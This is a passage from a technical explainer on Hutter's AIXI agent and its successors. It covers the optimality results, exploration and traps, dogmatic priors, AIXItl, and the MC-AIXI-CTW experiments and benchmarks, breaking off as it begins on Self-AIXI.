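The same sum also predicts percepts. For any possible sequence of future actions and percepts, it gives the total weight of the programs that would produce those percepts in response to those actions. Dividing by the total weight of all programs that fit the past would give an ordinary probability. Hutter leaves out the division because dividing every option by the same number doesn't change which is largest.

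Next, the equation multiplies the weight of each future by the total reward in it. The remaining symbols work backwards from the last step. The sum over e<sub>m</sub> gives the expected reward of each possible last action, and the maximum picks the best one. The sum over the previous percept then averages over the situations in which the agent might make this last choice, and so on back to the present.

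The maximum over a<sub>k+1</sub> comes after the sum over e<sub>k</sub> because the agent will have seen that percept before it chooses. AIXI therefore plans a response to every possible outcome. It then takes the first action, sees what happens and calculates again.

With only two actions and two percepts, an agent planning ten steps ahead has to consider 4<sup>10</sup> (about a million) futures, each weighted by a sum over infinitely many programs. Hutter's time-bounded version, AIXI*tl*, limits the length and running time of the programs it runs. In both versions the programs q describe only the environment, so the agent has no model of itself as part of the world.

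### Left or right

Suppose that only two programs fit the agent's history. Going left always gives a reward of 0.6 under both. Going right always gives a reward of 1 under the first program, which is 11 bits long, and 0 under the second, which is 10 bits long. The second program has twice the weight of the first, so the agent gives the second a probability of 2/3 and the first a probability of 1/3.

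If only one step remains, right has an expected reward of 1/3 and left is better. If m steps remain, the agent can try right once and then decide. If right pays 1, it keeps going right and collects m in total. If right pays 0, it goes back to left and collects 0.6 in each of the other m − 1 steps. Trying right is better than staying left when

$$\frac{1}{3}\,m+\frac{2}{3}\cdot 0.6\,(m-1)\;>\;0.6\,m,$$

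which is true when m is greater than 3.

If going right in the bad case also ended all later reward, trying right would be worth only m/3, which is less than 0.6m for every m. A situation like this, which the agent cannot leave and which gives little or no reward, is called a trap.

| Steps left | Stay left | Try right, then choose | Try right, if the bad case is a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
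| 3 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.53 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.93 | 3.33 |
| 100 | 60.00 | 72.93 | 33.33 |

In the version without the trap, AIXI explores if it has enough time to use what it finds. Curiosity doesn't have to be added to the agent, because the expected reward already includes the benefit of finding out. An agent that had to commit in advance to a fixed list of actions would never go right, however long it lived, because it could not act on what it found.

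In the version with the trap, the agent never tries right, so it never learns whether right was safe. If right was the good option, the agent loses 0.4 on every remaining step, even though it made the best decision given what it knew.

AIXI's decision depends on the lifetime m, or on the discount if there is one. Hutter calls the choice of this value the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. Making m infinite does not solve the problem. He imagines an agent that can take l days of holiday after √l days of uninterrupted work and gets reward only on holiday. If it lives for 110 days, it does best to work for 10 days and then rest for 100. If it lives forever, working one more day always earns a longer holiday later, so it never stops working and its total reward is zero.

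### Reducing familiar problems to AIXI

Hutter shows how to pose four familiar classes of problem to this agent. For each class, he starts with an agent that knows the true probabilities and shows that the general equation gives the right method. He then replaces the true probabilities with the universal mixture. He proves most of the first step but argues much of the second informally.

**Sequence prediction.** When the probabilities are known, the equation reduces to ordinary Bayesian prediction. Hutter's error bound for AIXI is weak and applies only to an agent that looks one step ahead. It allows about 2<sup>K</sup> errors on a computable sequence of complexity K. For a 100-bit sequence, that is about 10<sup>30</sup> errors, compared with 100 for Solomonoff's predictor. The bounds differ because every error eliminates half of the programs by weight in the proof for the predictor, but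 may eliminate only one program in the proof for AIXI. Hutter suspects that AIXI does much better than its bound, partly because he could not construct a sequence on which it makes more than roughly K errors.

In a game such as chess, a perfect opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the agent, so each sum over percepts has only one term. AIXI's equation then becomes minimax, the standard method of choosing the move with the best worst case.

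AIXI doesn't know the rules at first, and feedback from a single game comes too late to use in that game, so it has to play many games. Hutter sketches how this might go. If an illegal move counts as an immediate loss, the agent soon learns which moves are legal. It then learns to recognise losing positions and puts off defeat for longer, until it wins a game by luck or guesses that checkmating the opponent brings a reward. It can then work out the minimax strategy. If the opponent has weaknesses, it can learn these too and do better than minimax. The sketch is plausible, but it gives no bound on the number of games.

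In **function minimisation**, the agent proposes an input, the environment returns the function's value, and a lower value brings a higher reward. The function might be the cost of a car design, or how far a molecule's taste is from strawberry. Hutter uses a small example to show why the agent has to plan. A function assigns 1, 2, 3 or 4 to each of the inputs 0 and 1, and all 16 functions are equally likely. The agent tries input 0 and gets 2. The expected value for input 1 is 2.5, so an agent that minimises only the next result proposes 0 forever. An agent that minimises the total also considers that input 1 might give 1, in which case it could keep proposing input 1. It should try input 1 if more than three trials remain.

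As with theorem proving, the reduction ignores computing time. Hutter concedes that using AIXI to solve the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of towns, replaces a hard problem with an incomputable one. The reduction is more useful when the function is unknown, as with a person's taste in paintings, because then trials are the scarce resource.

**Learning from examples.** The environment shows the agent pairs, such as a picture and the word "tree", and sometimes a picture with the word missing. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it supplies a correct word. Because the agent observes these examples, the programs with the most weight soon contain the rule that connects pictures with words, whatever the rewards are. The agent needs the rewards only to learn to use that rule when a word is missing, which takes a few bits of information. An agent that learned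 from rewards alone would have to extract the whole rule from them. If the rule takes a million bits to describe and each reward is 0 or 1, that agent would need at least a million trials, and probably far more, since nearly all of the early rewards would be 0.

### What Hutter proved

AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises expected reward averaged under the universal prior, so its main guarantee, that no other agent has a higher average, follows from the definition. Hutter compares this to the standard Bayesian solution for slot machines with unknown odds. Statisticians start with a prior over the odds, calculate the play with the highest expected winnings, and regard the result as optimal by construction. The comparison is fair, but it means the guarantee is only as good as the prior.

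AIXI's predictions also converge in any computable environment, by the same argument as for Solomonoff's predictor. However, Leike and Hutter point out that they converge only for the actions AIXI takes. AIXI learns the value of its own policy but may stay wrong forever about policies it never tries.

A third result, from 2002, compares the agent with one that knows the environment from the start. A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class. Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimising for a class, then so is the Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are the members of that class. Such policies exist for several classes in which the agent can make up for early mistakes, including slot machines, classification tasks, repeated games, and ergodic Markov decision processes. In an ergodic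 Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get back to any state.

No policy is self-optimising for all computable environments. Hutter's proof uses two worlds. In one, the first action "0" leads to heaven, where every reward is 1, and the first action "1" leads to hell, where every reward is 0. In the other, the effects of the two actions are swapped. The agent has no information before it chooses, so either choice leads to hell in one of the two worlds.

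Even without traps, acting can be much harder than predicting. Suppose one six-digit code opens a lock and every other code earns nothing. Specifying the code takes about 20 bits. A predictor sees the right answer after each mistake, so it would need few attempts, but an agent learns only that its last guess was wrong. Some lock will take it a million attempts, whatever order it tries the codes in. Hutter concludes that no useful general bound for agents can depend only on the complexity of the environment.

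### The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the average that AIXI maximises into a definition of intelligence. They collected informal definitions by experts and condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure of the intelligence of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

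Here E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1, and V is the policy's expected total reward in environment μ. The limit on total reward makes discounting unnecessary. An agent that plays superb chess but can do nothing else scores low, because chess is a tiny part of the sum.

The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An environment with very complicated behaviour might give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter still assign it a low weight, because they want to favour agents that assume simple explanations first.

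The measure also distinguishes intelligence from success in a single case. In an example from Legg and Hutter, someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" For the first twelve, you get the note if you answer yes. By the thirteenth you have learned to say yes, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent person who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the intelligent answer, because the evidence made it more likely to succeed.

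AIXI has the highest score on this measure by construction. A policy's score is the weighted sum of its values across all environments, which equals its value in the universal mixture, and AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest value in that mixture. Its top score is therefore not independent evidence that it is intelligent. Anyone who doubts that AIXI is the right ideal has the same reason to doubt the measure.

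A computable agent can come as close to the top score as one likes. Leike and Hutter's version of the measure discounts later rewards, so an agent could store AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table and do anything afterwards. If each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 5%, rewards after the first 100 steps carry only 0.6% of the total weight. However, even with only two possible percepts, a table covering those 100 steps would need around 10<sup>30</sup> entries, and nobody has a way to compute them.

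### Why AIXI can stop exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally in every computable environment, at least on average over time. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), he showed that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior has this property, and his key step was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

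The choice between left and right shows how this can happen. Suppose there is no trap, right has only a 5% chance of being the good option, and each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 5%. Staying left is worth 12 points and trying right is worth about 11.8, so the agent stays left. It learns nothing new about the right-hand side, so it makes the same calculation at every later step. If right was good, the agent gets 0.6 points per step instead of 1 forever, although the true environment was on its list from the start. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, likewise note that Bayesian agents can fail even with a finite list of deterministic environments, all with positive weight.

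Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any other agent could do better. At each step, let the gap be the difference between the best achievable value from that point on and the value of the agent's own policy. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap goes to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gaps up to step n goes to zero as n grows:

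$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[V^{*}_{\mu}-V^{\pi}_{\mu}\big]\;\to\;0$$

A weakly optimal agent may make serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

Lattimore and Hutter's "Asymptotically Optimal Agents" proves that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal across all computable deterministic environments, for any computable discount. The proof uses two environments. In the first, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", since these would keep lowering its value. The second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards gives a reward of 1 for every "down" that follows a sufficiently long run of them. The agent never makes such a run, so it never discovers the difference and continues to receive at most 1/2.

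No computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. As in Putnam's argument against computable predictors, one can write an environment that runs the policy and gives a reward of 1 only for an action the policy does not choose. The agent then receives 0 at every step when it could have received 1.

An incomputable agent can be weakly optimal under geometric discounting, where a reward's weight shrinks by the same fraction with each step of delay. But Lattimore and Hutter proved that for some discounts that make an agent look further ahead over time, no agent can be weakly optimal, because it would have to spend too much of its time experimenting.

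### Dogmatic priors

Orseau's theorem leaves open how badly AIXI might do. Leike and Hutter answered this in 2015 by building priors that make it do almost anything. They take any computable policy, such as "always do nothing", and define an environment that behaves like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever deviates, it enters a state called "hell", where its reward is 0 forever. They give this environment most of the prior weight and divide the rest among all computable environments as usual. The result is still a universal prior because every computable environment has positive weight.

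An agent with this "dogmatic" prior obeys the policy unless it expects almost nothing from doing so. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the hell environment has 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture. Deviating leads to hell with probability 100/101, so it is worth at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. The agent therefore obeys whenever it expects an average reward above 0.01 from obeying. Experience doesn't change this, because the hell environment and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions while the agent obeys, so their relative weights stay the same.

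This can make AIXI perform badly even at simple tasks. If the policy gets only every third bit of a sequence right, an agent with the matching dogmatic prior also gets only a third of them right, which is worse than guessing by coin flip. Leike and Hutter note, however, that an agent that cares only about its next reward does succeed at sequence prediction, because threats about the future don't affect its choices.

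The same construction undermines the Legg–Hutter measure. If AIXI uses one universal machine and the examiner uses another, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. For some choices of the examiner's machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this is true of every policy. Any two different policies respond differently to some history. One of the computable environments reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as the first policy does and 0 forever to any other agent. The second policy does worse there, so it can't do at least as well in every environment. Pareto optimality therefore excludes no policy, not even one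 that acts at random. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, which depends on the choice of universal machine.

### Exploring at random

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than it calculates is best. Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent normally follows the best plan for the first environment on its list that fits the data. At step k it also has a 1/k chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log k steps. In its first million steps it would start about 14 bursts, totaling only a hundred or so steps. It never stops exploring, and the bursts keep getting longer, so it eventually finds rewards that it can reach only through a long run of unusual actions.

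Other designs explore less haphazardly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) analyses two of them. BayesExp has phases in which it takes the actions it expects to be most informative, and it is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon does not grow too fast. Thompson sampling picks one environment at random according to the agent's current probabilities, acts as if that environment were real for a while, and then picks again. Its expected gap goes to zero. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agents act on favourable hypotheses until the evidence rules them out, which works for any finite class of environments.

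Randomness also helps with strong optimality, since the proof that it is impossible covers only deterministic policies and doesn't rule out random ones. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn about which environment it is in. If its horizon is bounded, its value approaches the optimum with probability 1 in every computable environment, including those with randomness. Before this result, nobody knew whether any agent could do this.

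### The price of trying everything

Exploration of this kind is dangerous where mistakes are irreversible. In the version of the example where right is either the better option or a trap, the two cases look identical until the agent goes right. An asymptotically optimal agent has to find the better option if it exists, so it must eventually go right in both cases. A Thompson sampling agent would do so quickly. Each time it picks a hypothesis to act on, it has a one-in-three chance of picking the one in which right is better, so after ten picks it has almost certainly gone right. Out of 300 such agents, about 100 would gain 0.4 per step and about 200 would lose everything. AIXI with the same beliefs would stay left.

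*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states this as a general dilemma in which an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal, because any trap might contain a large reward. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) reaches the same conclusion. One of its authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, which he could only have found out for certain by jumping.

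The definition of asymptotic optimality does not count this loss. Once the agent is in the trap, no policy can earn any reward, so the gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value is zero, and the agent counts as optimal. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of these agents, therefore advises taking the criterion "with a grain of salt".

A stricter standard is regret, the difference between the reward the agent has earned and what the best policy would have earned from the beginning. An agent that falls into a trap adds to its regret forever. No agent can keep its regret from growing in proportion to time in general environments, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that an agent can do so if the environment lets it recover from its mistakes. Random exploration is a good answer to Orseau's theorem in environments that allow recovery, such as a video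 game that restarts after each loss. In a chemical plant, where mistakes can be permanent, AIXI's reluctance to experiment may be better, provided that its prior is sensible about what is dangerous.

### Choosing a better prior

The other remedy is to exclude bad priors. Leike and Hutter say we should regard the machines behind their examples as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive a definition from how easily universal machines simulate each other. He imagined jumping from machine to machine, with a jump more likely when the interpreter was shorter. He looked for the long-run share of time spent at each machine, but no such stable distribution exists.

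A simpler proposal is to pick a reference machine and accept only machines that can simulate it, and that it can simulate, with a short interpreter. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine. Their figures also suggest that a dogmatic machine could pass this test. For the dogmatic prior with a threshold of 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run programs for the ordinary one. The interpreter in the other direction has to contain the ordinary machine, the policy and the threshold, which are all short when the policy is "always do nothing". A change of machine that adds only 7 bits would hardly affect a predictor, but it can stop an agent from ever trying anything new.

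One could also teach the agent before it has to act. Hutter points out that if its early observations contain most of the information about the environment, the remaining complexity is small, and even a very weak bound on later mistakes becomes useful. This works for the lock, because someone can tell the agent the code. But it does not fix a dogmatic prior. While the agent obeys, the hell environment predicts the same lessons as the ordinary mixture, so no lesson can show the agent that disobeying is safe.

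## Computable versions of AIXI and the games they learned

No computer can run AIXI exactly, so researchers have developed computable versions in two main ways. Hutter's AIXI*tl*, from 2000, still has a theorem establishing its superiority, but it would take longer than the age of the universe to choose one action. MC-AIXI-CTW, from 2009, ran on an ordinary workstation and learned simple games, but it used a far narrower set of hypotheses.

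### AIXI*tl*: run every program, follow the highest rating

Hutter first tried counting only environment programs that are at most l bits long and answer within t computing steps. The agent can then finish its sum over programs, but it still plans by searching through every possible future. Hutter could show only that it beats other brute-force planners, and he called it useless in practice because brute-force chess programs play very poorly when limited to a reasonable time.

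AIXI*tl* therefore searches over policies instead. At each step, every candidate program outputs an action and a rating, which is an estimate of the total reward the program will collect if it stays in control. AIXI*tl* takes the action that comes with the highest rating. This would fail without a safeguard, since a program that always printed an enormous rating would win every time. Hutter's safeguard is to admit a program only if there is a proof that its rating never exceeds its true expected reward under the universal prior. The algorithm works as follows:

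1. Go through all strings of a chosen length, check which of them are valid proofs that some program never overrates itself, and keep those programs.
2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. Run each remaining program for up to t computing steps. If it hasn't answered by then, set its rating to 0, which is a safe estimate because rewards are never negative.
4. Take the action with the highest rating, observe what happens, and go back to the third step.

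AIXI*tl* runs about 2<sup>l</sup> programs for t steps each, so each action takes on the order of t × 2<sup>l</sup> computing steps. If t is a million and the computer performs a trillion steps per second, an action takes about 18 minutes when programs can be up to 30 bits long, which is less than four typed characters. Each extra bit doubles the time, so at 100 bits an action takes about 40 quadrillion years.

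The search for proofs takes additional time, although it happens only once. If the proofs are 1,000 bits long, there are about 10<sup>301</sup> strings to check. Hutter expects the proofs to be much longer than the programs they are about. He wrote in 2000 that removing the factor of 2<sup>l</sup> without giving up universality would probably be very difficult, and that he seemed to have "transferred the AI problem just to a different level".

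### What "superior" promises

Hutter describes AIXI*tl* as superior to any other agent with the same limits on time and length. The theorem behind this claim compares programs by their ratings, which are proven lower bounds. Whatever has happened so far, the program that AIXI*tl* follows has a rating at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof.

AIXI*tl* chooses the program with the best proven guarantee, which may not be the best program. Suppose that one program would earn 5 points on average and has a proof of this, while another would earn 9 but has a proof only that it will earn at least 0. AIXI*tl* follows the first. A neural network that plays superb chess would be like the second program, because nobody knows how to prove anything useful about its expected reward under the universal prior. Hutter doubts that complex programs can produce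 good actions without some kind of justification, but concedes that the justification may not yield a provable bound on reward.

The comparison also favors AIXI*tl* by allowing it about 2<sup>l</sup> times as many steps per action as its rivals, which get t. In Hutter's view, if a program that outperforms human intelligence exists, AIXI*tl* will match it within the same time "up to a (unfortunately very large) constant factor". The expected rewards in the proofs are averages under the universal prior, so AIXI*tl* depends on the choice of machine, as AIXI does.

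### Removing the limits

Calculating AIXI's action more and more precisely would not remove the limits, because AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning that no algorithm can keep revising its guess at AIXI's action and always settle eventually on the right one. Leike and Hutter attribute this partly to ties. If two actions have exactly the same value, the one with the higher estimate may keep switching forever.

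In *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, Katayama (2018) removes the length limit and the timeout in a different way. He writes the environment programs in a language in which every program halts, such as a typed lambda calculus. The agent can then compute the value of each action to any required precision, even though the list of programs is infinite. He also adds small random amounts to the prior weights so that the probability of an exact tie between two actions' values is zero.

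This agent considers more environments than AIXI*tl* does, since such a language can imitate any Turing machine run with a timeout. It doesn't cover all computable environments, because no language in which every program halts can express every computable function. The agent also has no limit on its computing time, so it helps show what is computable in principle but is no easier to run.

### Trees instead of programs

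Before 2009, researchers had run close approximations of AIXI only in tiny settings, such as repeated games with two actions per player. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, replaced both computationally demanding parts of AIXI. They used a mixture of simple tree models instead of the mixture over all programs, and random sampling instead of exact planning.

The agent stores its history as a string of bits and predicts each new observation and reward one bit at a time. A tree model predicts the next bit from the last few bits, and the shape of the tree determines how far back to look. For example, one tree might look only at the last bit if that bit is 1, but also look at the bit before it if the last bit is 0. This tree has three contexts, written with the most recent bit first: 1, 01 and 00. The model counts how many 0s and 1s have followed each context.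 If *a* zeros and *b* ones have followed a context, the probability that the next bit is 1 is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1). After three 1s and one 0 in the same context, for instance, the probability of another 1 is 0.7.

Nobody knows in advance which tree is right, so the agent averages over all of them up to a maximum depth and gives smaller trees more weight. The number of trees grows extremely fast. There are 5 trees with a depth of at most two bits, 26 with at most three, and about 2 × 10<sup>45</sup> with at most eight. Context tree weighting, an algorithm that Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, computes the exact average without listing them. It keeps one large tree with counts at every node and combines them from the bottom up:

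$$P_n=\tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{\text{counts}}(n)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

Here P<sub>counts</sub>(n) is the probability of all the bits seen in node n's context, computed from the counts at that node alone, and P<sub>n0</sub> and P<sub>n1</sub> are the combined probabilities for the two contexts that look one bit further back. Half of the weight goes to trees that stop at this node and half to trees that continue. Each new bit changes only the nodes on one path through the tree, so the work per bit grows in proportion to the tree's depth.

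Suppose that the maximum depth is one bit and that the agent predicts the eight bits 01010101, having seen a 1 just before them. The model with no memory uses only the counts, four 0s and four 1s, and gives the sequence a probability of about 0.001. The model that uses the previous bit gives it about 0.075, because 1 always follows 0 and 0 always follows 1. The two models started with equal weight, so the second now has 98.6% of the total weight, and the weighted average of their predictions gives about an 89% chance that the next bit is 0.

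Actions enter the history too, but the agent doesn't predict them, because it chooses them. It keeps a separate tree for each bit of the observation and reward, so that it can learn what each bit means. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) describes a simpler version that used a single tree for all the bits and did equally well or slightly worse.

Veness and colleagues proved that the agent's predictions converge if the next observation depends only on a fixed number of recent steps and the rules never change. The average squared error falls roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, where n is the number of steps. They also argue, less rigorously, that the agent can approach the optimal average reward in such environments if it can always recover from its mistakes.

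### Planning by sampling

Exact planning is impractical even in tic-tac-toe. There are 9 actions and 19,683 ways to fill the board with crosses, noughts and blanks, so a planner that looks two moves ahead without being given the rules has to consider more than 30 billion combinations of actions and boards. MC-AIXI-CTW instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and samples the promising ones most often.

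To choose an action, the agent imagines hundreds or thousands of futures. It draws each imagined observation and reward at random from its own predictions. In situations it has already imagined, it picks the action with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

The first term is the average total reward that followed action a after history h in earlier samples, scaled by the number of remaining steps m and the range of possible rewards β − α. The second term is a bonus for actions the agent has rarely sampled. In it, T counts visits and C is a constant. Suppose C is 1, one action has a scaled average of 0.6 after 90 samples, and another has 0.5 after 10. The totals are about 0.83 and 1.18, so the agent samples the second action next.

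When the agent reaches a situation it has not imagined before, it adds it to the search tree and imagines random actions until it has looked m steps ahead. It then updates the averages along the path. During each sample, it also updates its context trees with the imagined bits, because it would learn from those observations if they were real, and it undoes these updates before the next sample. With enough samples, the estimates converge to the values that exact planning would give under the same predictions.

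In principle this agent, like AIXI, explores whenever the information should earn it more reward than it gives up by exploring. In the experiments it planned only 2 to 12 steps ahead, which is usually too short for new information to increase its reward. Veness and colleagues therefore made it choose random actions during training, with a probability that shrank at every step. In tic-tac-toe, about 61% of its moves were still random after 500,000 steps.

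### What it learned

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems and one large one. It began each with no knowledge of the rules. After training, they turned off its random moves and measured its average reward over 5,000 steps, so the scores don't reflect mistakes it made while learning.

In the two mazes and the 4 × 4 grid, the agent has to find a goal with little or no information about where it is. In Tiger, one of two doors hides a pot of gold (worth 10 points) and the other a tiger (−100). Listening loses the agent 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, the gold is worth 30, but the agent starts out sitting, can hear the tiger only while seated, and has to stand up to open a door. The other problems are tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moves at random, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always repeats rock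 after winning with it, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards.

The table shows how much experience and thinking time the agent needed to play near-optimally on a machine with two quad-core 2.53 GHz processors. The last column gives the scores with a simpler planner.

| Problem | Steps of experience | Search time per action | Average reward per step | With the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
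| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Some of these scores can easily be compared with the best possible. In Kuhn poker, no player in the agent's seat can average more than 1/18, or about 0.056, against a perfect opponent. In Tiger, the best strategy is to listen until one door is ahead by two reports, which earns about 1.08 per step, so the agent's 1.12 includes a little luck. In tic-tac-toe, a win is worth 2 points and takes at least three moves, so no player can average more than 0.67 per move.

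Rock-paper-scissors has a subtler solution. The agent should play scissors, which on average neither gains nor loses, until the opponent beats it with rock. The opponent always repeats rock after winning with it, so the agent can win the next round with paper. This strategy earns an average of 0.25 points per round, which the agent achieved.

Two earlier learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, did no better on any of the problems and worse on some. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and it could not play tic-tac-toe because it had to list every possible observation at each step. U-Tree did well on most problems but became too slow to train for long. One weakness of the comparison is that U-Tree had no public reference code, so Veness and colleagues had to write their own version, though they tuned it for each problem.

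The large problem was a version of Pac-Man with about 10<sup>60</sup> possible states. Instead of seeing the maze, the agent received 16 bits at each step about nearby walls, ghosts in its line of sight, and food that it could see or smell. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, and its score rose with both experience and search. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. The listed rewards include nothing for catching a ghost, so it is unclear how much this lowered its score. It also behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight.

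### Faster implementations in 2026

People still use MC-AIXI-CTW as a reference agent, and newer software runs it faster. *Even better Open-source AIT Software* (Noah, March 2026) reports benchmarks for Infotheory, a free library written in Rust. On one thread of a laptop processor, the Intel Core i7-8850H, Infotheory's version of the agent ran 70 to 140 times as fast as the Python version, PyAIXI, and 1.4 to 3 times as fast as the C++ reference version. It also used less memory than either.

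The speed did not change how well the agent played. In 18 trials, Infotheory's agent earned the least reward of the three 6 times, the most 5 times, and the middle amount 7 times. If all three versions learned equally well, each result would come up about 6 times. According to Infotheory's *Developer Testing and Coverage*, the benchmark uses the same rules for Kuhn poker and rock-paper-scissors in all three programs and puts the rewards on one scale. The post gives only the order of the rewards, not their sizes, so a small difference could go unnoticed.

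Changing the algorithm can save more time than changing the programming language. Infotheory also includes AIQI, an agent that predicts its future reward directly instead of planning. Noah found that it ran 5 to 10 times faster than the library's own MC-AIXI. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, AIQI earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW in every experiment with a limited computing budget.

How much a speedup helps depends on the design. A version of MC-AIXI-CTW that runs 100 times as fast can sample 50,000 futures in the time the original takes to sample 500. For AIXI*tl*, the same speedup would raise the maximum program length by less than 7 bits.

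### Which shortcut costs the most

MC-AIXI-CTW falls short of AIXI in its planning and its hypotheses, and it learns each game from scratch. To test how much planning matters, Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that used the same learned predictions and the same number of samples. The simpler planner tries each possible first action, continues with random actions, and picks the first action with the highest average reward.

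The scores barely changed on six of the eight problems. In rock-paper-scissors, the simpler planner earned a fifth less reward. In Extended Tiger it failed completely, because reaching the gold requires a precise sequence of listening, standing up and opening the right door, which random actions rarely complete. Its score of −0.97 is close to what an agent would get by listening forever. Veness and colleagues suspect that planning mattered little elsewhere because their problems were simple, and that an accurate model was more important. The test did not measure the effect of much longer plans, since both planners looked equally far ahead.

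More computing power can improve the agent's planning, but it cannot add a hypothesis the agent lacks. In Pac-Man, each step takes 26 bits and the trees use only the last 96 bits of history, so the agent remembers fewer than four steps. This may explain its behaviour in empty corridors, where the last four steps all look alike.

A context tree learns about each context separately, so a longer memory would not be enough. Suppose that the agent sees 20 random bits, then a 1 if the number of 1s among them was even and a 0 otherwise. A short program can express this rule, and if it is 100 bits long, Solomonoff's predictor should make at most about 100 mistakes before getting the rule right. A context tree has to learn the answer for each of about a million patterns, and it can only guess when a pattern is new, so it would make around 500,000 mistakes. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic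 to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound, which neural predictors now handle routinely.

The most visible drawback in the experiments was that the agent had to learn each game from nothing. It needed five million steps to master a poker game with three cards, and half a million moves for tic-tac-toe. Someone could tell AIXI the rules in its first observations, but MC-AIXI-CTW could not use a rulebook, because 96 bits hold only a dozen characters of text. Designers can instead build the knowledge in by hand. The demonstration *Monte Carlo AIXI* uses the same kind of planner with hypotheses that are all gridworlds, so its agent can learn only gridworlds.

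The narrow set of hypotheses therefore seems to be the most serious loss, because it also prevents the agent from using what others already know. But Veness and colleagues point out that their mixture can be combined with any other predictor of the same kind, and Infotheory lets users plan with a trained neural network instead of the trees. Any replacement must be able to undo its updates after each imagined future, which is why Infotheory excludes one of its own compression programs from planning. The proof of convergence applies only to the trees, so an agent that uses a neural network instead loses that guarantee.

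## Agents that predict their own actions or returns

AIXI and MC-AIXI-CTW predict how the world will respond to their actions, but they choose those actions by searching through possible futures. Later designs rely more on prediction to choose actions. Self-AIXI replaces most of the search with a prediction of its own behaviour. AIQI has no model of the world and predicts only how much reward will follow each action. A universal imitator has no built-in goal. It predicts which action would come next in the pattern it has seen, and takes that action.

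### Self-AIXI: acting slightly better than predicted

AIXI discards its plan after every observation and searches again from scratch. The game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero avoid some of this repeated work by training a neural network to predict the moves that their search finds, then starting later searches from these predictions. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues sought a theoretical account of this practice by defining a universal agent that relies on it as much as possible.

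Self-AIXI keeps two Bayesian mixtures. AIXI's mixture over environments, ξ, predicts observations and rewards. A mixture over policies, ζ, predicts the agent's own next action from the actions it has taken so far. After history h, the agent takes the action

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\;Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

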